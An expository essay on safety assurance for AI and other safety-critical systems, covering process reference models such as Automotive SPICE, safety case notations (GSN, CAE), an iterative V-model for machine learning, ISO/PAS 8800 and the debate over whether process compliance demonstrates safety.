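# Safety cases for AI systems: general process models and system-specific arguments

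## Process models, safety cases and release decisions

Safety assurance is the part of engineering in which developers give other people grounds to believe that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. The nuclear, aviation and car industries have practised it for decades, while makers of artificial intelligence (AI) are newer to it. The grounds are of two kinds. The first concerns the activities the organisation carried out and the records it kept. Engineers describe this work with a process reference model, a general description of development and checking processes by purpose and expected outcome, which applies to any product. The second concerns the system itself and is set out in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that this particular system is safe enough in a given setting. Someone then has to make the release decision, which determines who may use which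 version of the system and under what conditions.

### Describing a process by its purpose and outcomes

Automotive SPICE is a process reference model for embedded systems in vehicles, meaning a car's electronics and the software that runs on them. The Quality Management Center of the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA QMC) maintains it. A preview of version 4.1, *Automotive SPICE® Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), appeared in April 2026, and by July VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2026) referred to the version as published. The preview contains 32 processes, from project management to hardware design, including five for machine learning.

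Each process has a statement of purpose and a list of outcomes, the results expected if the process has worked. The purpose of Machine Learning Model Testing, for example, is to ensure that a model meets the requirements the developer set for it, both as trained and as deployed. The two versions may differ because training often needs more powerful hardware than the car carries. The process has six outcomes. The developer has defined a test approach, created a test data set, tested the trained model, derived the deployed model from it and tested that too, linked requirements to tests and tests to results, and sent a summary of the results to everyone affected. Supporting practices add detail, such as that the developer must set pass and fail criteria and must not train on the test data. The project team still has to decide how many test images to use and what error rate to tolerate.

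VDA QMC explains this restraint by distinguishing three levels at which people use the word "process". The "what" level covers the goals and the reasons for them, the "how" level covers methods, tools and workflows, and the "doing" level covers the actual performance of the tasks. Automotive SPICE stays at the "what" level because a "how" that suits company A may be useless to company B, even though both can aim at the same outcomes.

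Automotive SPICE therefore states that it is not a life cycle model. A life cycle model puts phases and activities in an order in time, with loops where needed, and so belongs to the "how". Automotive SPICE groups related characteristics of one technical topic into what it calls a process, and it neither prescribes nor discourages any order among these processes. It is also not a blueprint, because it does not fix the form of the documents. For example, the process for analysing system requirements does not oblige a company to keep them all in a single specification.

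An assessor interviews staff and inspects their work to find out whether a company achieves the outcomes, then rates the process on a capability scale from 0 to 5. The assessor collects process evidence, such as reviews, audits and records, about how people developed and checked a system. Product evidence is about the system itself and includes test results, analyses and operating data. One document can be both. For example, a test report is process evidence that the test took place and product evidence of how the model performed.

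The classical V-model is a common way to arrange development processes. Down the left arm of the V, engineers move from requirements to architecture to the detailed design of single units, and at the bottom they build the units. Up the right arm, they test the units, then the assembled components, then the whole system, checking each against the specification at the same height on the left. In Automotive SPICE, for example, software verification checks the finished software against the software requirements, and unit verification checks each unit against its detailed design. The V-model suits software that people write line by line from a specification. The behaviour of machine learning systems also depends on data, which has prompted an iterative, data-based variant of the model.

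### Arguing that one system is safe enough

In a safety case, the developer starts from a specific system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and gives a safety case four components. The objectives are the safety requirements the system must meet. The arguments are claims which, if true, together imply that it meets them. The evidence supports those claims. The scope is the operational context the safety case covers: the system's users, tools, permissions, environment and safeguards. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers presume the system unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

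As an illustration Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Reduced to three lines, the argument runs:

> On these terms of access, the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, because a model below certain capability "red lines" could not cause such an event even if it tried, and this model is below all of them. The expert consultation, the capability tests and the report of the external red team (outsiders who try to provoke harmful behaviour) show this.

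Critics can find weak points even in a sketch this short. The capability tests provide evidence only about where the model stands relative to the red lines. The case relies on experts to put those lines in the right place, and it is hard to see how consulting them could by itself support a figure as small as one in ten million. The scope also needs monitoring, because the sketch includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, and the developer must prepare a new case once progress has used up that margin. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case of this kind would be sound, even for near-term systems.

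The conclusion of a safety case must concern an outcome. A developer might report that it tested a system with the best available techniques, which describes a process, or that the design follows a standard, which describes a product. Both statements can support the case, but the developer still has to explain why, given this evidence, the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Two ways of writing the argument down

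Real safety cases are much longer than three lines, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. The most fully documented notation for this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community of practitioners, maintains it in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN has six core elements, and the last column of the table below gives an example of each from the sketch above.

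| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The model does not pose unacceptable risk in this deployment |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the lower claims support the higher one | Argument over each capability red line |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Capability evaluation report |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that limits or explains a claim | Access for anyone with a free account |
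| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement without support in the case | A year's gains from prompting stay within the margin |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for a claim or strategy | Why these red lines and no others |

In a GSN diagram, arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run from a claim to its context. The diagram may not contain loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. A hollow diamond under a claim marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cautions that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts but does not make that argument true.

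Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the British consultancy Adelard, has three elements. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is what the author cites to support it, and an argument explains why the evidence, or a set of lower claims, is enough. GSN spreads that explanation over strategies and justifications, while CAE puts it all in the argument. In *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the UK Ministry of Defence presents GSN alongside claim trees, which it regards as a simplified version of GSN. The choice of notation makes no substantive difference. The international standard for assurance cases (the wider family, which also covers properties such as security) requires no particular notation, and according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022), it places no requirements on the quality of the content either. With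 either notation, an author can start from a template, a reusable argument with blanks for the particular system.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

Safety cases are older than these notations. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because the rules did not encourage developers to assess their systems' safety comprehensively. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended safety cases for the British offshore industry.

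Many early safety cases were long prose reports, and reviewers might have to work out the argument for themselves. In the 1990s, Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York, and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at Adelard, put an explicit, structured argument at the centre of the safety case. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal reasoning. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) date from those years.

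The use of safety cases has spread, but it is less certain that they make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who themselves work at York, report little empirical evidence of benefit and suggest asking whether a regime of safety cases does better than the alternatives, and under what conditions. Buhl and colleagues point out that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. This is some evidence of benefit, but the main review of practitioners' views relied on published literature and interviews, and people who have spent months on a safety case are unlikely to judge its worth impartially.

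AI developers became interested in safety cases for much the same reason as the older industries did, because nobody could write adequate rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, experts have little confidence about which measures would reliably make a frontier system safe, any rules would soon be out of date, and the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. A safety case lets the developer choose its methods but requires it to justify them. By 2024, several companies had also published safety frameworks, which are standing policies on how they assess and reduce severe risks across all their models. If a framework includes a threshold for dangerous capability, a safety case for one model would have to show that the model stays below the threshold and explain why staying below it is safe enough. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the developers that had taken up the idea of safety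 cases by 2024.

### Three questions about one system

People may have three separate questions before a launch. An assessor can use a process reference model to judge whether the developer did the work properly. A good safety case shows whether this system is safe enough in the setting where it will be used. Whoever has the authority then decides whether to release it.

Suppose a company builds pedestrian detectors for two driverless shuttles and puts both through the model testing process described earlier. One shuttle will cross a university campus at walking pace in daylight, and the other will serve a city route until midnight. The engineers derive test scenarios from the requirements, keep the test data out of training, test both the trained and the deployed models, and trace every result back to a requirement. Both detectors pass, but the city shuttle's detector misses people in dark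 coats after sunset. The customer's requirements for that shuttle covered rain, fog and gravel roads but omitted darkness, so the test set contains no night scenes.

The assessor can correctly give both projects the same high rating for testing, because that process checks compliance with the requirements and both detectors comply. Yet only the campus shuttle is safe enough for its route. An alert assessor of the requirements work might have noticed the gap in the city shuttle's requirements, but if the omission began with the customer, all the later documents would be consistent with one another. Conversely, a careless team may produce a shuttle that happens to be safe, although with poor records it will have trouble proving that the vehicle it tested is the one it ships.

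The release decision does not follow automatically from the safety verdict. The university might turn down a safe shuttle because it cannot afford staff to supervise it. The bus operator might accept the city shuttle for daytime service only, which changes the operational context and calls for a new safety case with a narrower scope. Automotive SPICE also has a process for this stage, Product Release. One of its outcomes is that somebody approves the release against defined criteria. VDA QMC leaves the content of those criteria to the company and its customer, so a company could follow the process faithfully with criteria that do not cover driving in the dark. In the procedure that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and only then does it go to the decision-makers, typically a board of directors or a regulator.

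## What a general process model specifies and what it leaves open

The classical V-model fits machine learning poorly because engineers choose a neural network's architecture and data, but training produces its behaviour. Nobody writes the rules by which it recognises a lorry. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) argues that a process model for such systems needs explicit places for real and simulated data, and that the process should run in a loop. A vehicle on public roads keeps meeting situations its designers did not foresee, and the classical V-model has no stage for monitoring a system in use or revising it afterwards.

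### Three processes from automated driving

Researchers and companies had already adapted the V-model or replaced it, and Ullrich and colleagues compared three of the results.

VVM (Verification Validation Methods), a German research project on automated vehicles, keeps the V shape and starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the automotive term for the road types, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system has to work. The project reduces the endless variety of traffic inside the ODD to a manageable set of scenarios and uses them both to design the vehicle and to test it. An assurance argument accompanies the work from specification to the assessment of the remaining risk. Ullrich and colleagues adopted the V shape and the practice of referring every stage back to the ODD, but they dropped the scenario database because building one is worth the cost only for some applications.

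Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, calls its process a safety determination life cycle. Before launch, it treats its performance figures from simulation and test drives as predictions. After launch, it compares them with what happens on the road and revises both the vehicle and the development process. Its engineers also review the safety case itself, checking from the top down whether the claims and acceptance criteria are reasonable, and from the bottom up whether the evidence is trustworthy and representative. Ullrich and colleagues adopted the cycle of prediction and correction but replaced the several layers and perspectives of Waymo and VVM with a single view.

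Tesla's data engine is a loop for collecting training data. The company trains a network on a starting dataset and installs it in customers' cars in shadow mode, where it receives the sensor data but does not steer. More than 200 automatic triggers detect discrepancies in the network's estimates of where nearby objects are and how they are moving. Tesla labels the situations that set off a trigger, adds them to its dataset and its tests, retrains the network and returns it to shadow mode. Ullrich and colleagues see a similar loop at OpenAI, which filtered undesirable data before training its image generator DALL-E 2. The idea of learning from selected field data comes from the data engine, which requires a large fleet already on the road. The most important decision for safety is when to let a network control the car, and according to Ullrich and colleagues, Tesla has not explained its argument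 for moving a network from shadow mode to control.

### The stages of the iterative model

The new cycle starts with the ODD of the whole system. Engineers then write a function-specific ODD for what they are building, whether a complete driving system or a single component, and state what it must do. Next they translate this into a data-specific ODD, which covers the function's inputs and their range, rate and noise. At this point vehicle specialists hand over to AI specialists. Ullrich and colleagues make the translation a separate stage because the two groups use different vocabularies and can lose part of a requirement between them.

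Below that point the work divides into two strands. In one, engineers define the range of permissible architectures (the architectural design domain) and then choose one. In the other, they specify what the data must contain (the data design domain) and then generate a simulated dataset, which should cover the whole specification. Keeping the specification separate from the dataset helps engineers diagnose failures, because they can check whether they specified the wrong data or failed to produce what they specified. System development joins the two strands, usually by training the chosen architecture on the simulated data, and completes the left arm of the V.

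The right arm goes up through five evaluations in increasingly realistic conditions. Engineers first test the system on simulated data that they held back from training. They then collect a smaller real-world dataset to the same specification, adapt the system to it, and test again on held-back real data. The third evaluation is silent testing, in which the system runs on live input in the real world but its output has no effect. The output first takes effect in the fourth evaluation, on a proving ground. Finally, the system goes into trial operation throughout its ODD.

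If the system passes, the developer deploys it, monitors it and collects further data. If a serious, unanticipated flaw appears, the developer must withdraw the approval and repeat the whole cycle, starting with the operational design domain (ODD). Ullrich and colleagues see something similar in what the American robotaxi company Cruise did after one of its cars hit a pedestrian. Every later round still uses simulation, because recorded data contain only dangerous conditions that someone has already met, while engineers can simulate conditions that no one has met yet without hurting anyone.

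Suppose the makers of the city shuttle, whose customer forgot to mention darkness, had used this model. The simulated and real datasets follow the same specification, so neither would contain night scenes, and the pedestrian detector would pass the first two evaluations. Silent testing on the evening route would be the first good chance to notice the missed pedestrians, if somebody compared the detector's output with what was there. The engineers would then trace the fault back up the left arm. If the data design domain had included darkness, the fault would lie in the production of the dataset. If only the data-specific ODD had included it, the data design domain would need correcting. In this case darkness would be missing even from the ODD, so they would have to add it there and revise every later stage.

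### The same model for a vehicle and for one sensor

Ullrich and colleagues sketch how the model would apply to automated driving on German motorways. The vehicle travels at up to 120 km/h and other vehicles at up to 160 km/h, in varying weather and in traffic that ranges from jammed to fast-moving. This ODD is the same whether a team is building the complete driving system, its perception, or only the detector that processes data from the lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. The later stages become narrower, as the table shows.

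| Stage | Driving system | Perception | Lidar detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-specific ODD | Sense, plan and act; overtake, merge, exit | Detect, classify and track objects; find lanes, signs and lost cargo | Detect objects and free space |
| Data-specific ODD | Perception reaching 200 m ahead and behind; motorway maps; 10 updates a second | Vehicle state with typical sensor noise; a model of the surroundings 10 times a second | Raw lidar data reaching 150 m; detections 10 times a second |
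| Architectural design domain | From separate modules to one network trained end to end | Constant all-round view, or a view that depends on the situation | A range of deep neural networks |
| Adaptation to real data | Adjust modules and their interaction | Adjust parts of the perception architecture | Fine-tune the network |

Teams can also use the levels to locate faults. Perception does not normally act on the world, so its results should be the same on the proving ground as in silent testing. If they differ, the team has reason to look at related components. Teams can also use findings from one level to refine another.

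The sketch describes how to proceed and contains no results. Ullrich and colleagues call it an academic illustration and do not derive its figures. For instance, a lidar detector that reaches 150 metres is not enough on its own for a driving system that needs 200, so somebody has to show that other sensors cover the remaining 50 metres.

### What the developer still has to supply

Each of the five evaluations needs a pass criterion. Ullrich and colleagues derive these criteria from a safety argument, which they leave to the developer. They explain that the argument depends on the system, its surroundings and the applicable regulations, so a model that contained a safety argument would no longer be general. The developer must also decide how much real-world data is enough. Ullrich and colleagues therefore say that they do not offer a full safety assurance leading to approval, and that following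 the model "does not inherently ensure the development of safe systems".

Because a general process model leaves the choice of method open, a maker of warehouse robots and a maker of lorries can organise their work in the same way, even if one relies on statistics and the other on traditional analysis. Researchers still disagree about what counts as good evidence for the safety of AI, so a model that required one method might soon be out of date. VVM and Waymo go into much more detail about acceptable risk, which makes their processes harder to use outside driving.

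Two companies can complete identical cycles with very different standards. One might require the shuttle's detector to miss no more than one pedestrian in 100,000 and the other no more than one in 100, and both would have evaluated the detector against a criterion and passed it. The framework from Ullrich and colleagues requires a developer to enter some criterion at each stage, but the developer could copy a figure from the last project, and no stage requires a reviewer to ask whether the figure is justified. Ullrich and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that their framework forces developers to create, evaluate and refine a safety argument, and so has Waymo's review of credibility built in. In their own comparison of the processes, they mark safety assessment as absent from their model.

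### A more prescriptive life cycle

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification for AI in vehicles. It supplements two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as specified but whose specification or performance is not good enough for the situation. Parts of the same product can fall under different standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, explains that a conventional component for preparing the input stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system.

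ISO/PAS 8800 lists objectives, requirements and work products for each phase of the AI safety life cycle. A separate clause on the safety argument covers its context, the categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets and the evaluation of the finished argument. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the life cycle begins with constructing that argument and defining AI safety requirements. Ullrich and colleagues do not include such a stage in their process model.

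Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the life cycle for BSI, the British standards body. His example is a detector that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. He starts with an analysis of the whole vehicle, which yields the number of stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the detector need not succeed in every one. Taking into account the frame rate, the braking distance and the software that makes the driving decisions, he arrives at three safety requirements:

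- The detector must find a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- It must rarely report a sign that is not there. The wording is ambiguous, but Hawkins presumably means in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins translates the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, because machine learning engineers cannot easily train a network against requirements stated in metres and miles. The score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well it outlines the signs. It must be at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

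He derives five data requirements from these two machine learning requirements. For example, the images must resemble those from the car's camera and show signs found on British roads. The dataset has about 52,000 images from Germany, so the developers remove signs that Britain does not use. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because they have too few real ones. They then train many candidate networks and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. People who took no part in development prepare the verification data, including combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in poor light. The chosen network keeps a score of 0.9 until the artificial haze in the images reaches 0.5 on the test's scale.

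Hawkins adds a fragment to the safety argument after each of five phases. Developers have much firmer obligations than in the iterative V-model. They must trace each requirement to its source, justify their choice of technology, set pass and fail criteria for every test, and report known weaknesses to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team might then, for example, prohibit self-driving in thick fog.

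But none of the numbers comes from the specification. Hawkins's threshold of 0.90 has to represent all three safety requirements, and it is not clear that it can. A detector that never raised a false alarm and outlined every sign perfectly, but found the sign in only 92% of the frames taken within 80 metres, would score about 0.92. It would pass the threshold but miss the 95% requirement. Hawkins says that developers must justify the threshold and describes how to check it against the position requirement, but he does not carry out the check. He also wants a detector that copes with fog as well as a competent driver does. To show this from the haze result, somebody would have to relate the haze scale to real fog and to human eyesight. His example covers only one pass through the life cycle and leaves out some of the requirements, so a real project might fill these gaps in a later pass.

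At the top of the chain, Hawkins also gives no figure for how many missed signs the vehicle analysis allows. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a general criticism on this point, that users of ISO/PAS 8800 have to assume somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for the AI component. No such breakdown exists for the cars it discusses, which drive themselves under certain conditions but may ask the driver to take over.

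ISO/PAS 8800 acknowledges that it cannot give detailed process or product requirements that would reduce the risk of an AI system to an acceptable level (quoted in a presentation by the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs). It offers principles for an argument that each project must make for itself. ISO (2024) limits the document's scope mainly to machine learning in general, without the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, and already lists it for revision. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a study of large language models in cars, finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 incomplete for such models.

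### When to write the argument

If the criteria for each test come from the safety argument, developers need at least an outline of it before they start testing. For a long time they worked in the reverse order, which *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) calls the historical view of safety case development. Engineers finished the design and the safety analyses, and somebody then wrote the safety case as a separate task. Kelly lists three consequences. The developer may discover too late that no satisfactory argument is possible and have to redesign the product. The writer has to defend the design as it stands, and may rely on probability estimates where a different design would have allowed a firmer argument. Engineers also forget why they made particular decisions, so some of the best reasons are missing from the case.

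The British nuclear company BNFL learned to consider the safety case early while designing its Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield. Its designers settled on a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards so serious that nobody could write a convincing case. They redesigned the plant at great expense, again without considering the safety case, and ran into other serious problems. Only the third redesign, which included the safety case in its requirements, produced an acceptable plant. Kelly takes the story from a talk about the project and remarks that few practitioners are willing to publicise such failures, so the evidence for his view is largely professional experience and a few cases like this one.

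In what Kelly calls the integrated view, the argument develops along with the system. British defence standards provided for three versions of the safety case: a preliminary one after developers had reviewed the requirements, an interim one after the initial design and early validation, and an operational one, with complete evidence, just before the system entered service. Other industries choose other milestones. The operators of the Sizewell B nuclear power station presented safety cases before first loading fuel, before first generating power and before supplying the national grid.

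A preliminary safety case can be useful even before there is a detailed design to assess. Kelly, Bate and colleagues give an example from aircraft engines in *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*. They wanted to replace a central engine computer with several processors on a shared data connection, which would save weight and cost but attract close scrutiny because it was new. At this stage they could already allot the control system a budget of one failure per million flight hours. They could also list the claims they would later have to support, for instance that the system detects a faulty processor within a set time and that it never runs out of computing resources. They knew from experience that engineers are bad at predicting how much computing such a system will need, so they chose an architecture to which they could add processors and recorded the reason in the argument. If they had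 written the case last, they might have discovered a shortage of computing resources only after building the hardware.

The historical view has survived in the car industry. Hobbs, Joyce and Diemert (2024), in *Driving the Development Process from the Safety Case*, observe that people often see the safety case as the "wrapping up" of the safety process. They report that in several industries, starting the safety case early helped engineers derive safety requirements, shape the architecture and concentrate testing where it was most useful. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, recount the earlier paper's comparison of two standards. A reader of ISO 26262 could see the safety case as something to complete shortly before deployment, while a reader of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, could see it as the foundation for developing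 the product.

Loba and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 allows developers to return to earlier activities, although its V-shaped diagram suggests a sequence. The order of work can still affect the quality of the argument. Engineers who gather their evidence first tend to build the argument around the evidence they have, and Loba and colleagues trace serious accidents, including some in aviation, to this bias.

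### An argument with a life cycle of its own

Kelly's three versions are rather coarse for an argument that engineers may revise hundreds of times. Loba and colleagues propose a separate life cycle for the argument, alongside the vehicle's. They took three requirements for it from the literature and added three from their own expertise.

In the first phase, baselining, developers choose a framework of reusable argument templates that are not specific to any vehicle. Two methods from York, AMLAS for machine learning and SACE for autonomous systems, provide such templates. In the evolution phase, developers adapt the framework as the design takes shape. They fill in blanks (instantiation), remove parts that do not apply (elimination) and add missing parts (extension) until one revision is ready for deployment.

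Continuous maintenance begins when the vehicle enters service. Kelly and McDermid had already warned in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that new regulations, new evidence and design changes can all undermine an existing case. Loba and colleagues add safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that developers attach to individual claims. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the developers look for the cause. They may then correct an assumption or the threshold, change the structure of the argument, or amend the framework for later projects.

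The example concerns automated lorries that travel between logistics centres. The ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall, so a lorry can leave its ODD while still on the motorway if it starts to snow heavily. It must then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place. The top claim is that a lorry that leaves its ODD does not cause unreasonable risk. The framework supports this with the claims that the system correctly determines the relevant conditions and that it recognises from them when it has left the ODD. The developers specify the relevant conditions, which here are road type and snowfall.

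Even if both claims are true, the lorry might recognise the snow and drive on. The developers therefore have to add a third claim, that the system starts the manoeuvre once it has recognised the exit, and provide evidence for it. Loba and colleagues left this gap deliberately to show how an argument is extended, and they add that such an omission would also be a reason to improve the framework. Their life cycle gives developers a chance to find the gap, but the developers have to notice it by thinking about how the lorry behaves in snow. If they overlook it, they can go through the same phases and still produce an orderly argument that lacks its most important step. Loba and colleagues have not yet published an example that develops a whole argument up to deployment.

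The same holds after launch. One indicator in the example is the rate at which the system fails to recognise heavy snowfall, but Loba and colleagues do not set a threshold for it. If the lorries exceeded the threshold the developers had chosen, the developers might find it too strict and raise it. They might instead have to fit better sensors or restrict where the lorries may drive. The life cycle allows either response, and the developers can choose between them only by finding out how dangerous it is for a lorry to keep driving through snow it has not recognised.

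## Does following a sound process show that a system is safe?

A developer can complete every stage of a process and still miss a serious hazard. Even so, engineers in several industries treat compliance with a process standard as good grounds for trusting a system. They rarely spell out the reasoning, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Compliance: the developer followed a certain process.
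2. Track record: systems that come out of this process are usually safe to the required degree.
3. Likeness: the new system resembles those systems in the respects that matter for safety.
4. Conclusion: the new system is probably safe to the required degree.

The argument is inductive, so its conclusion is only probable even if all the premises are true. That alone is no reason to reject it. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) observe in *Software safety* that safety arguments are nearly always inductive, because too much about a complex system remains uncertain. How much to trust the conclusion depends on the evidence for each premise.

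### Compliance

An assessor can check compliance by inspecting records, but the records may lack important evidence. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, by Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, gives the example of model checking, an automated search of a design for states it should never reach. A company may prove that it carried out the search even though the engineer responsible had no training in formal methods and overlooked design faults. Ul Muram and her co-authors built a tool that looks for such missing evidence in a computer model of the process, and they illustrated it on the plan for a spacecraft's attitude and orbit control software. The tool can detect that nobody has recorded the designer's skills, but someone still has to find out whether the designer has them.

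Aviation authorities put great effort into checking compliance. For many years, the main guideline for aircraft software was DO-178B, which the American standards body RTCA published in 1992 and later replaced with DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration leaves much of the checking to engineers it approves who work for the manufacturers. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) concedes that this looks like a conflict of interest, but adds that these engineers may know the system better than any outsider and that the arrangement makes far more people available for the task.

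A developer can also satisfy a requirement and lose its benefit. For the most critical software, DO-178B requires engineers to write tests from the requirements and then use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the decisions in the code. Rushby identifies three purposes MC/DC may serve: making the testing thorough, forcing engineers to write very detailed requirements (because vague ones would not yield tests for every branch of the code), and exposing code that no requirement accounts for. A developer who generated the tests from the code might reach the same coverage but lose the last two benefits. DO-178B allows alternative methods that meet the intent of an objective, but RTCA did not write down most of the intents.

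### Levels of rigour

The track record premise is about safety "to the required degree", which standards define by levels. Engineers consider what could happen if a function failed. The worse the consequences, the higher the level they assign and the more demanding the techniques they must use. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system in continuous use, SIL 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Each step down allows ten times as many, so the upper limit for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

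DO-178B has five software levels, also called development assurance levels. For each of the top four, the table lists the number of objectives and the failure rate that regulators tolerate for the corresponding aircraft condition. The fifth, Level E, is for software whose failure would have no effect.

| Level | Worst consequence of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
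| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | No figure | 28 |

Rushby explains the origin of the 10⁻⁹ figure with an example. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which makes 100 conditions per aircraft. If the fleet is not expected to lose an aircraft to any of these conditions in its lifetime, each condition may occur at most about once in 10⁹ hours.

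Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one per billion hours by testing before release, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. According to Habli and colleagues, tests can generally demonstrate software failure rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. Engineers can use data on similar parts to estimate how often a hardware component will wear out, but software fails because somebody made a mistake in the specification or the design. Standards therefore call for a more rigorous process where engineers cannot measure the failure rate.

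Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between meeting a failure-rate target and complying with a standard. The target concerns how often the software will fail, while compliance gives people confidence in the outputs of the process, such as test results and proofs. Someone has to explain why a given amount of confidence matches a given failure rate, and the standards don't. RTCA warned in DO-178B that a software level does not imply a failure rate. From Level B to Level A, for example, the tolerable rate falls by a factor of 100. The developer has to meet one more objective, MC/DC, and have independent people carry out more of the work, but no calculation connects these extra requirements with the factor of 100.

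Rushby credits Littlewood and others with an explanation of why more evidence of correctness might make failures rarer. It starts from the possibility that a program has no dangerous fault. If *q* is the probability that it has one, and *f* is the rate at which it would fail if it did, the expected failure rate is *q* × *f*. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault remains, and a failure every 10,000 hours if it does, the expected rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Reviews and tests that find nothing wrong lower *q*, so a stricter level could bring a lower failure rate even though nobody can measure that rate directly. But the calculation needs a value for *q*, and the obvious source is the record of earlier programs at the same level.

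### Do stricter levels produce fewer faults?

The figures that critics of levels cite most often come from the Hercules C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Before taking delivery, the UK Ministry of Defence decided to have outsiders assess the aircraft's safety-critical software (Granville and Harrison, 1998). The assessors used static analysis, which examines code without running it. Lloyd's Register analysed about half of the software, and a company called Aerosystems analysed the rest.

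*Issues in Safety Assurance* (Thomas, 2003) summarises the figures from *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001). Programs in C had one anomaly in every 6 to 60 lines. Code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada suited to mathematical proof, had one in every 250. About 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety, including unsent warnings and misleading data on displays. Level A and Level B code did not differ significantly.

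The study cannot support Thomas's inference that the practices required at higher levels had no effect on defects. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Daniels (2019) recalls leading one of the teams at Lloyd's Register. The schedule was tight, and most of the code had not yet been through the full DO-178B verification when the analysts examined it. Levels A and B differ mainly in how thoroughly developers must test, so the analysts could hardly have detected the benefit of the extra testing before it was finished. They also left out the lower levels, which have far fewer objectives, because analysing everything would have cost too much.

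The count of anomalies is a crude measure too. In an earlier message in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, Daniels (2014) recalls about seven categories, from defects that affected flight safety to spelling mistakes in the documents. Suppliers also varied widely, and the best C program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program. Daniels worked on the worst program, which by a later count had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its code did not match its design, and its design did not match its requirements. The choice of supplier and language may therefore matter more than the level. But only one program was written in SPARK, so the data cannot separate the merits of the language from the skill of the people who chose it.

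Accident records do not settle the question either. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly explain in *Software Safety Arguments* that investigators find it hard to detect software failures in accidents, companies keep failure data secret, and the required failure rates are so low that failures should almost never appear. In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) looked for evidence that risk varies with level. He did not consider his assessment conclusive, but wrote that "at minimum the assumption" behind the levels "seems questionable".

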